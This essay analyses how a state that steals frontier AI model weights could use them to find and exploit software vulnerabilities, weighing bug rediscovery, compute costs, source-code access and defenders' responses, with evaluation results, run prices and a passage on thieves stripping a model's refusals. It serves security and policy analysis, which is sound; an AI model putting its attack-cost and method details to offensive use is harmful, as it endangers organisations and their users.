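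The human and AI figures aren't strictly comparable. Once a software maker has published a fix, people have little reason to report the bug again, so the human figures leave out people who would have found it a little later. In the AI experiments, each run searched the unfixed code from scratch. But the difference between about one in eight and at least half is too big for this to explain all of it. If defenders are running the same model and fixing what it finds, a state used to keeping zero-days for years should expect to lose the easy ones from a stolen model within weeks, which gives it a reason to use them quickly.

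### Whether the supply of bugs runs out

Finding more bugs than the thief and fixing them helps defenders most if there are few enough to fix them all. In a 2014 speech that he quotes in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, the security analyst Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question he credited to Bruce Schneier. Fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy every one on the market, at ten times any rival bid, and publish them all. He added that code written by machines might change his analysis.

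In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Holley argues that defects are finite, based on two observations from the Firefox work. Mozilla had found no kind of bug that people can discover and Mythos Preview can't, and the model had found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. In the past, an attacker could spend months of expert work on a bug that no automated tool would catch. Mozilla expects that advantage to disappear as the model becomes able to find the bugs that experts can.

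Chauvin leans the same way. He guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they reviewed, because nobody had properly looked at most of it before and severe bugs are often simple to spot. He makes exceptions for a few kinds of bug, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations. If he is right, a thief who steals the model after defenders have finished such a review will find much less than they did.

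On the other side, Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* treats the thousands of zero-days that AI models have found in heavily audited software as proof that vulnerabilities are dense. The company builds a system for ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, which is worth more if nobody can fix them all. *The Knowing Machine* also says Geer has accepted that vulnerabilities are dense, but in a later essay for Lawfare, he and Dave Aitel still put the question at the top of their list of unknowns.

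Stanislav Fort and the other *HoF-Bench* researchers work at AISLE. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account that its system discovered all twelve zero-days announced in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, an encryption library. Three of them had survived more than 25 years of audits and fuzzing. This record can support the view that bugs are dense, since experts had missed these for decades, or the view that they are finite, since a new and much stronger method found only a dozen.

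Reporters find the same kernel bugs every day, which would almost never happen if the bugs were as numerous and as evenly hidden as those in Anderson's example. There must therefore be a set of fairly easy bugs small enough to exhaust. It is still unknown what harder bugs remain, and the formula shows why this matters. If the illustrative program had a million more flaws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in a run, the thief's 100 runs would find about 100 of them and the defender's 300 runs would find about 300 others, with almost no overlap. The thief's exclusive finds would rise from 16 to about 116, and tripling the defender's runs would make almost no difference to the extra 100.

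This is Anderson's contest again, with identical models on both sides. Sharing a model protects the defender only from bugs that the defender has the resources to search for thoroughly. If serious bugs are finite, each fix permanently reduces the thief's options, and the defender slowly gains an advantage. If there is a vast supply of very obscure bugs, the thief can always find a few more by continuing to run the model. Fixing bugs would still be worthwhile, because it removes those the thief is most likely to find. A reader commenting on Schneier (2015), *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, similarly argued that if attackers and defenders searched in exactly the same way, patching would be worthwhile even if bugs were dense.

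Schneier's post was about Geer's method for estimating the total number of vulnerabilities. Several teams test the same software independently, and the overlap between their finds indicates how many are left, much as ecologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by how many they catch twice. If two teams find 100 bugs each and share 50, the estimate is 200 bugs. If they share only one, it is 10,000. With two runs of the same AI model, the method would underestimate the total, because both runs favour the bugs that are easy for that model. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, even the best pair of runs covered only 60.4% of the flaws found across all runs.

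Even if the supply of vulnerabilities is finite, developers add to it as they write new code. Mozilla warns that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that their bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Existing vulnerabilities may also take longer to run out than expected. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) analysed how fast the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD were running out. According to a note later added to the paper, a larger dataset showed this starting later and going more slowly than Ozment had predicted.

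*You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (Gaynor, 2026) proposes an answer that works whichever side is right about the numbers. Developers should remove whole classes of bug at once, as Anderson's new compiler would have done. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, prevent most of the errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This also removes the one-in-a-million bugs that neither side has found yet. Gaynor expects maintainers to object that simple fixes already leave them too overwhelmed for large technical changes, and replies that the flood won't stop until they make those changes. But the changes are expensive even for well-funded teams. Mozilla adopted the memory-safe language Rust early, and it still can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older Firefox code.

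## Compute: whether the side that spends more wins

The number of flaws each side finds depends on how often it runs the model, and every run uses computing power, which costs money. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), Drew Breunig argued that to make a system safe, a defender has to spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. He compared this to the proof-of-work puzzles behind some cryptocurrencies, in which computers guess numbers until one fits a rule. Cleverness doesn't help with these puzzles, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often.

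Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, replied that the comparison fails because enough guesses will always solve the puzzle but may not find a bug. A model that keeps examining the same code eventually runs out of new lines of thought, and after that it is limited by its intelligence. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. To find it, a model has to work out that the code fails to check where a range of data starts, that a number can overflow, and that together these lead the program into a branch it should never enter. The weaker models he tried sometimes flagged the first two problems but didn't work out how they combined. He therefore expects better models, and faster access to them, to matter more than chips.

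A theft removes much of this disagreement, because attackers and defenders with identical weights face the same limit on which flaws they can find. More compute can help only with flaws that the model finds on some runs and misses on others. How much it helps depends on how soon extra runs stop turning up new flaws.

### How soon a search runs dry

Models differ a lot in how many more bugs they find when given more tokens. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search twelve components of the Windows kernel for bugs, with no hint of where to look. Each model could write up to 3 million tokens per component, and a bug counted only if the model supplied code that crashed a fresh copy of Windows. The table shows how many new bugs three of the models found with each successive million tokens, totaled across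 the twelve components.

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | $37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | $11 |

Grok and DeepSeek behaved much as Sanfilippo would predict. Grok still submitted 12 reports during the last stretch, but only one identified a valid new bug. Inspecting the right code wasn't enough to find a flaw, either. In 77 of the 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had inspected the faulty function by the same point in its budget but never reported a bug there.

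Sol, the strongest of the seven, was still producing many findings when its budget ran out. Extra compute seems to help the strongest models most, and a thief would want the strongest model available. But Sol's search cost only about $360 per component, so the returns from spending more may well flatten at budgets that Microsoft or a state would consider small.

Repeated scans with a weaker model brought diminishing returns in one test. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) scanned Pillow, an image-handling library, ten times using GPT-5 mini with identical settings. The second scan added 32 findings on average and the third added 18. Three scans found 76% of what all ten found, and the paper estimates that the ten found about 80% of what this setup could ever report. Not every finding was a real vulnerability.

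Spending more seems to help least with business-logic flaws, where a program runs as written but lets people do things they shouldn't, such as approve their own expenses. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes a test that let models exceed the usual limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Seven of the ten tasks stayed unsolved, and five of the eight successful attempts finished within the usual limits. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts, so the test doesn't show what a thief could do with a model that strong after removing its refusals.

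### Attacks on a simulated network

Breunig based his argument on a different kind of test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It is run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, and has about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts on one machine with no special privileges, as if it had already broken in. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

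AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this network and a smaller industrial one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, with no plateau, and the person running the model needed no extra skill to benefit.

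Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs at 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version finished it in six of ten runs in AISI's later tests. No model that AISI tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

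Performance doesn't keep rising forever as a model uses more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at five models on the same network and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens, while two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. This fits Sanfilippo's idea that the model sets a ceiling, although Mythos Preview may also have levelled off because it had few steps left to complete.

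These tests measure how well a model attacks a network, not how well it searches a program exhaustively for bugs. AISI built a route through the network, and the model only had to find that route. A defender cleaning up a program has to find every flaw the thief might find, without knowing how many there are. The Last Ones also has no defenders, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. It therefore supports Breunig's claim that attackers gain from spending more, but provides little evidence of how much defenders must spend to stop them. The Windows results are better evidence of that.

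### What ten times the compute buys

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the chance of success. AISI and the security firm Irregular found roughly this pattern on shorter hacking tasks (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). If each doubling adds four percentage points, then ten times the compute, which is a little over three doublings, adds about 13 points. A side that had succeeded 30% of the time would now succeed 43% of the time, and another 13 points would take a hundred times the original budget. A side with a tenth of its rival's compute would therefore be at a disadvantage but could still compete.

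A better model can improve results as much as using ten times as many tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If that trend continued, it would need about a billion tokens to reach the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a similar tradeoff, in which a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to match the other model. When both sides have the same model, neither has this advantage.

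The richer side can also start more attempts instead of making one attempt longer. Crosley (2026) calculates in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and the target stays the same. A model that fails for the same reason every time gains much less from trying again, and a live network's defenders may notice the first failure and change the network. The thief avoids that risk when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, because nobody else sees the failed attempts.

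Each attempt still has to be long enough to succeed. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten short attempts at The Last Ones would probably produce ten failures, because a success required 30 million. Very long attempts also waste money. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, the cost per success falls and then rises, because more runs continue after a fatal mistake or hit a problem the model can't solve. A sensible attacker would find the length at which success is cheapest and use any further compute for new attempts or other targets.

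A big compute advantage counts most when it is spread across many targets. With ten times the chips, a thief can attack ten times as many organisations at once, and a defender can scan ten times as many programs, without the diminishing returns that come from working on a single target.

### The price of a run

Breunig put the cost of one 100-million-token run with Mythos Preview at $12,500. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a run of the same length at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

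Crosley found that the gap arose mainly because Breunig had priced the whole budget at $125 per million tokens, Anthropic's rate for text that Mythos Preview wrote. Text that the model read cost $25 per million, and an agent reads far more than it writes because it rereads its earlier work at every step. This doesn't fully explain the $85 figure, which works out to 85 cents per million tokens, because Opus's list price for reading was $5 per million. Caching probably explains the rest, since providers store text that the model has already processed and charge much less when the agent sends it again.

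Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus, so a run probably cost around $425, in line with Crosley's estimate of a few hundred dollars. With three successes in ten runs, a completed attack would have cost about $1,400. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a newer model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, and at those prices the same run would cost about $136. A thief pays only for chips, electricity and staff, rather than list prices.

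Searching for bugs is also cheap. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or less than $20 each on average, according to Carlini and colleagues. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Bigger operations cost more. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it would take a skilled person, so an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. At the Opus runs' average price, a billion tokens cost $850. A single operation of this kind would probably not strain a state's budget, nor would pre-empting it strain a large software company's. Compute becomes scarce only when one side wants to run thousands of these efforts at once.

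### When both sides spend more

Breunig asks which side spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their spending together. In their model a program has N vulnerabilities, and each side finds a random selection of them. The attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The defender misses a share (N − D)/N of the vulnerabilities, so the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

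A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds 10, the attacker gets about nine zero-days, because the two sides probably have only one bug in common. If each side finds 50, the attacker gets about 25. The number falls to about nine when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. More search effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first, while there are many places defenders haven't looked, and helps defenders later, when few of those places are left.

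Under the formula, outspending the attacker is neither necessary nor sufficient to eliminate zero-days. If the defender finds 50 of the 100 bugs and the attacker finds five, the defender has put in ten times the effort, but 2.5 zero-days still remain on average. If the defender finds all 100, none remain, however much the attacker spends. The formula therefore implies that a defender should worry less about the attacker's budget than about how much of the program is still unsearched.

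Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- Fully defending a weak point stops attacks there. For software, this means that users have installed the fix.
- Defenders can cover every weak point if they invest enough.
- At some lower level of investment, attackers can find a point that defenders have neglected.
- The attack as a whole fails if every point holds, but has a real chance if even one doesn't.

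The most doubtful condition is that defenders can cover everything. This again depends on whether the bugs run out, and the basic model leaves out the bugs that new code adds.

It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, which is wrong when both use the same weights. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked this assumption and found that overlap between the discoveries favours the defender. The imaginary program from the previous section, with its 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard flaws, shows the effect of a shared model when both sides make the same number of runs and the defender fixes everything it finds.

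| Runs by each side | Flaws that only the thief finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57 |
| 10 | 163 |
| 100 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 3,000 | 5 |

The thief does best when each side makes around ten runs. At the OpenBSD search's price per run, ten runs cost about $200, so a defender who takes the problem seriously could get past this stage in an afternoon. This suggests that the stage favoring attackers may be short for well-funded defenders, although the example's numbers are invented and a real program could have far more hard flaws.

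For other organisations, the attacker's advantage might not end. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that the theory assumes defenders will invest, when many organisations barely do. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If a defender does nothing, the thief can use every vulnerability it finds, and more compute lets it find more. Murphy and Stone argue that many such organisations have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled hacker's time. They lose that protection when a model can attack them for a few hundred dollars.

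### Who has more to spend

There is more public evidence about China's compute than about any other potential thief's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. The world total was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

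Five per cent of that is about 750,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate of about 2.7 million, including smuggled chips and computing power rented from Western clouds. A colleague who worked from demand instead of supply got 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk warns that both figures could be wrong. Running a stolen model on rented chips would be risky, so the thief's usable total is probably lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million.

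Neither side can use all its chips for hacking or defence. American developers need theirs to train new models and serve paying customers, and Chinese companies have the same needs with less hardware. A state hacking group would have to compete with its own country's AI industry for chips.

A state that stole a model might not need many chips to match the help defenders are getting, however. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and other defenders. At about $2 per chip-hour, a rate based on a bill that Crosley quotes, that money would rent about 5,700 chips for a year. If those are H100s, that is 0.2% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. Matching the $1 billion in subsidised access that OpenAI promised over six months would take about 114,000 chips for those six months, or 4% of the estimate. These comparisons are rough, because developers charge more for access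 than the chips cost them, and a thief's chips may produce less text per hour. But they suggest that a determined state could match one company's support for defenders without much trouble, and would struggle to match everything defenders could spend.

### One target or shared code

Defenders spread their spending over many programs, while a thief can choose a few. Suppose defenders spend $100 million scanning 1,000 programs, or $100,000 each, and a thief spends $10 million on only ten, or $1 million each. The thief has a tenth of the money but outspends the defenders ten to one on every program it chooses. At $20 a run, the thief gets 50,000 runs on each of those programs and the defenders get 5,000.

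This concentration helps the thief more when there are many obscure bugs. If all ten programs resemble the imaginary one above, the thief can expect less than one exclusive flaw in each, because 5,000 runs are enough to find nearly everything. If each program also has a million of the one-in-a-million flaws from the previous section, the thief can expect tens of thousands. Concentration is therefore most dangerous in large, messy software that defenders can't search thoroughly at any realistic price.

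Defenders can pool their spending. Breunig points out that when companies rely on the same open-source library, each benefits from what all of them pay to secure it. If 10,000 companies contribute $100 each, the library gets $1 million of scanning, more than most of its users could afford alone. He therefore disagrees with programmers who would have AI rewrite library functions privately to avoid depending on other people's code. A private version might reduce the risk from outsiders' code, but only its owner would pay to check it.

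Breunig also admits that a popular library is a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it. He thinks the market value of an exploit determines how much a defender has to spend. That value may understate what a state would spend, because access to a rival's government could be worth far more to it than any criminal would pay. Even so, defenders who pool their spending probably have the edge in widely used code. A thief's extra spending yields less and less once the easy flaws are gone, while each fix protects every user who installs it. This advantage depends on companies contributing, and each has a reason to let the others pay.

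Nobody else will pay to search a company's own software or network setup for flaws, so a thief who concentrates on that company is competing with its budget alone. The search can cost little. When AISI tested a copy of its own research platform, a frontier model found a five-step attack route for under £150 in tokens, according to Crosley. Many organisations could afford that, but if they don't look first, a thief with the same model could find the same route for about the same price.

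## Source code and inside knowledge of the network

Running the model costs the thief and the defender about the same, but they can often give it different material. A software maker has the program's source code, and a network's operator has its configuration files, passwords and logs. The thief may have only a compiled program or a web address.

### What source code adds

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with names and comments that explain what each part does. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions a computer runs, and throws away the comments and many of the names. Most software reaches its users only as a binary, according to *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026).

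A model that has the source code can plan its search. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then started their agents on the highest-rated files. A file that only sets constants would get a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents could also add debugging code and run the program to check suspected bugs. The source also makes it easy to build the program with Address Sanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory, so there is little doubt about whether a bug is real. Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, and all 112 were genuine.

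A model that has only the binary must reverse-engineer it first. A disassembler lists the machine instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs C-like code that could have produced them. This code usually lacks the original names, so the model has to work out what each piece of data is for. Automatic bug detectors built for source code tend to do worse on reconstructed code or fail altogether, according to *VulDec* (2026).

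A model attacking a remote service has no copy of the software to take apart, so it can only send requests and study the replies. The defender may log each request.

### The same model with and without source

Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, tested models with and without source code for XBOW, a company that sells automated break-in tests of live websites. The tests used open-source web applications frozen at versions with known flaws, and a model passed only if it proved within 80 actions that it could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 without the source code. When both models also had the source code, it missed 55% fewer, so the code must have reduced Mythos Preview's misses by a larger proportion than Opus's. If better models get more out of source code, hiding it hinders a thief with a frontier model more than a criminal with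 a weaker one.

The models did worse without the live site than without the source code. XBOW has a commercial interest in that result because it makes its money from live sites. The result is still fairly persuasive for web applications, because every flaw in the test was visible in the code, which should have favoured the source. The models did best with both. A thief can get both for any open-source web application by installing a private copy. For a closed-source one, the thief has only the live site, where the defender may be watching.

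The best measurements for compiled programs come from the Windows kernel study by Kim and colleagues. Without Microsoft's source code, their models found 146 distinct flaws that were still present in a Windows build released nine months after the one they searched. Kim and colleagues then varied what GPT-6 Sol had to work with, for example by removing symbols, the names of functions and data that Microsoft publishes to help people debug Windows. The table shows how many bugs Sol found across the twelve components with two million tokens per component.

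| What Sol had | Bugs found per run |
|---|---|
| Binary Ninja disassembler, with symbols | 87 |
| IDA Pro disassembler, with symbols | 85 |
| Ghidra disassembler, with symbols | 70 |
| Ghidra, without symbols | 44 |
| No dedicated disassembler | 23 |

The first three figures are averages of three runs, and the last two come from single runs. With Ghidra and symbols, Sol had found 46 bugs after its first million tokens, so removing the symbols roughly doubled the number of tokens it needed to find that many. The whole drop was in file-system drivers, and the missing symbols made no clear difference elsewhere. The last row matters less for a thief, because anyone can download Ghidra for free.

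The doubling probably underestimates what the thief loses by not having the source, since it reflects only the missing names. Outsiders can't measure the full loss because they can't repeat the search with Microsoft's real code. But even if closed code made each bug ten times as expensive as Sol's $37, a state could still afford hundreds of them.

Anthropic's own account goes further but gives fewer numbers. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from a binary without symbols. They gave new agents the reconstruction and the original binary, and told them to check anything they found against the original. The agents found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that could take servers down remotely, and firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. Carlini and colleagues don't report how often the method failed. The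 vendors had not fixed any of the flaws, so outsiders couldn't check them.

Keeping source code closed used to protect programs partly because few people could reverse engineer them well. A state that steals a frontier model can use the model to do this work, given enough tokens, so closed code still slows the state down but is no longer much of a barrier.

### Open, proprietary and one-of-a-kind targets

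Attackers and defenders can both read the source code of open-source software. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which UK government teams used frontier models to scan departments' public code repositories. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that the teams had found more than 400 vulnerabilities by June 2026. A thief with an equivalent model could have read the same repositories and would probably have found many of the same flaws. Since public code gives neither side an edge, the advantage depends more on who searches first and how quickly defenders fix the flaws.

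The maker of a proprietary program has an advantage over someone who has stolen the model, because it can run the model on the source code while the thief works from the binary. The advantage ends if the thief steals the source as well. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, September 2026) reports a case in which researchers reached private code with a model's help. A state that could copy terabytes of weights out of an AI company could probably also copy a software vendor's source, which is usually much smaller and open to many more employees. The vendor might believe it still had the advantage long after losing it.

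Some systems exist in only one place, such as a hospital's network, with its own mix of products, home-made scripts and forgotten settings. Ziegler writes that many exploitable problems come from configuration, from choices made during installation, or from joining two parts that are each safe alone, and don't appear as obvious defects in the source code. Only the operator can inspect all of this directly.

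*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) gives some idea of how much such knowledge helps. It tested five open-source hacking agents on 50 vulnerabilities in web applications. Agents given accurate details of a vulnerability exploited it up to 90% of the time. Working alone, they found only about half of the vulnerabilities, mostly because they misread the messy output of their own scans. This gap overstates the operator's advantage, since an operator knows the settings but doesn't know in advance which of them are dangerous. The agents were also probably weaker than those a state with a frontier model would use.

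There is less evidence on network configuration than on code. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a large review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, excludes configuration because there is no comparable way to check whether it is correct. A crash proves a memory bug, but the same firewall rule may be a mistake at one company and deliberate at another.

### Anderson's case for symmetry

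In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that, under certain conditions, opening a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument starts with how testing improves software. Testers remove the bugs that show up most often first. After ten minutes they will probably have found a bug that appears every ten minutes on average, and after t hours most of the bugs left take longer than t hours to appear. Adding up the chances of all the remaining bugs gives a failure rate of roughly

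K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once every 10,000 hours.

Now suppose that hiding the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. This slows an attacker down by a factor of λ. But if the testers also had to work without the source, their t hours did only t/λ hours' worth of testing and left more bugs behind. The failure rate that the attacker meets is

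(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

and λ cancels. With λ at 5, for example, 10,000 hours of testing do the work of 2,000. An attacker with the source would then break the program in about 2,000 hours, and one without it would need five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson's 2005 restatement of the theorem, lists its assumptions. There must be enough bugs for averages to hold, and the bugs must be independent and follow the same distribution. People must find them at random, and makers must fix each one immediately. Anderson did not think real software met these conditions. He meant the theorem to direct attention to where it fails, because those failures determine whether open or closed code is safer in a given case.

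A shared AI model makes it more realistic to assume that λ is the same for attackers and defenders. In 2002, attackers might have been much better at reverse engineering than a vendor's testers, which would have made λ smaller for them. When both sides use the same model, they gain the same speed from source code, provided they both have it.

Two parties running the same weights tend to find the same easy bugs, so the assumption that people find bugs at random is wrong in a way that helps the defender. The assumption that bugs are fixed immediately is also wrong, but this helps the thief, because opening the code helps the thief find bugs faster right away and protects users only once the fixes arrive.

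Anderson expected a vendor's private access to its source to matter little. A vendor might have dozens of testers who could read the code, but tens of thousands of outsiders would later try the finished product. Even with λ at 100, the outsiders would soon do more effective testing than the insiders. A vendor with the same model as the thief can now run thousands of AI agents on its source, so outsiders no longer do most of the effective testing. λ also no longer cancels, because the vendor searches with the source and the thief searches without it. Closed code then has an advantage, but only if the vendor does the searching.

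Anderson's formula also describes software that has already been tested for a long time. He warned that a new type of attack could temporarily upset the balance between open and closed software, because an attacker can quickly browse the Linux source to see whether Linux is vulnerable but needs much longer to test Windows. The arrival of a much stronger model has a similar effect on every program at once. This may be the best theoretical argument for closing code temporarily.

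### Repositories that closed in 2026

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source in April 2026 after five years as an open-source project, though it kept an open version called Cal.diy for hobbyists. It's FOSS reported co-founder Bailey Pumfleet's argument that finding flaws used to take real expertise and that AI had changed this. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) quotes him attributing the decision to the risk to customers' data and promising to reopen the code if the situation changed. An early commenter there replied that Cal.com could use AI to fix the code instead.

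A bigger closure followed at NHS England, which runs the English health service. It told staff that all source code repositories had to be private by default from 11 May 2026 unless an exception was formally approved (Digital Health News, *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the effect of new AI models. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, links the decision to vulnerabilities reported to the NHS through Project Glasswing. Näder (2026) complained in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that the withdrawals were still going on in late November, although NHS England's own standard requires new code to be open and reusable.

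Critics responded quickly. Terence Eden, an open-source advocate, wrote in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that it was too late to hide code that others had already copied, and that AI tools could analyse binaries and probe websites without the source code. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded code to be public, added in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that closing code mainly limits who can help find and fix problems. Kimmich and John objected in *Open by Default After AI* (2026) that NHS England had published no account of the threat it feared and no evidence that closing several hundred repositories took any real advantage from attackers.

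The point about existing copies is strong for old code, but it weakens as programmers change the code still in use. Anderson observed that experienced testers expect most bugs in recently added code, and that the source makes it easier for an attacker to tell which code is new. Someone with an old copy of a closed repository can't see later changes. The point about binaries is also weaker for a web service, because the program runs on the owner's servers and outsiders have no binary to analyze. They can still attack the live site, which Ziegler found more useful than the source.

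The imaginary program with 1,000 flaws gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If the code is public and the defenders make 300 runs to the thief's 100, the thief finds about 16 flaws that the defenders miss. If closing the code halves the thief's chance of finding each flaw in a run, in line with the Windows result, and leaves the defenders' chance unchanged, that number falls to about nine. But if outsiders also stop searching and the defenders lose a quarter of their runs as a result, it rises to about 16 again.

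Closing source code therefore makes most sense for an owner that does nearly all the searching for vulnerabilities itself. Outsiders probably did little searching in most NHS repositories before 2026, which supports NHS England's case. But the government's hackathon teams worked on public repositories, and closing the code makes it harder for them to access.

Three days after the NHS deadline, the UK's Government Digital Service published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which mainly recommended keeping code open by default and closing it sparingly. It argued that exploitation risk comes mainly from weaknesses in systems and from failing to fix them quickly. It said that publishing source code doesn't create the weaknesses, though it can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty", and that AI may increase that effect. In Open Source For You's *Open Source Policy Reversal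 At NHS England Amid AI Driven Security Push*, cybersecurity expert Saif Abed called the NHS closure "a sensible temporary step", but he wanted a funded plan to go with it.

Both positions depend on what defenders do next. Keeping code closed for a few months helps if the owner uses that time to scan the code and fix its flaws. Otherwise, anyone with an old copy or access to the live site can still look for the same flaws.

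Public repositories sometimes expose credentials as well as code. In November 2026, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported more than 100 serious flaws and advised security teams to check for exposed secrets. The same week, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) described leaked credentials found by the firm ControlPlane. A leaked password gives the thief some of the inside knowledge that normally only the operator has. If someone has already copied the password, changing it helps but closing the repository doesn't.

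### What the operator of a live network knows

A network's operator can read every configuration file, see which machines trust each other and collect logs from all of them. A thief outside the network has to discover the same things by probing, which leaves traces. The logs are useful even after a successful break-in, as they were at Hugging Face.

An operator can also build a copy of the network and attack it with the model, as AISI did with its own research platform. An attack that goes wrong doesn't damage the real network, and no alarm stops it early. The thief can't build an accurate copy of somebody else's network without first getting in and exploring it.

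Operators can also change the network during an attack. Cancelling a stolen password, disconnecting a machine or moving a service makes the thief's map of it out of date.

Defenders leave much of this advantage unused. An organisation may store logs that nobody reads, or have lost track of machines it installed years ago. An intruder also starts to learn what the defender knows as soon as they compromise the first machine, because it may hold passwords and settings for others.

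Defenders also have to keep the network working. A hospital that disconnects its patient records to stop an intruder may do as much harm as the attack. A thief who accidentally crashes a machine may lose a foothold and some secrecy, but doesn't have to keep the hospital running.

### A contest with one model on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured how much having to keep services running handicaps a defender. They used capture-the-flag matches, a hacking game in which players break into computers to find hidden pieces of text. Here, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each team had to protect its own while attacking the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

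The 23 matches lasted 15 minutes each and produced 46 team results. The defending agent had full administrator access to its own machine, while the attacking agent got only the address of its target. The platform checked throughout each match whether each machine's services still worked.

| What counts as success | Team results | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other team's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
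| Defender finds a vulnerability | 28 of 46 | 60.9% |
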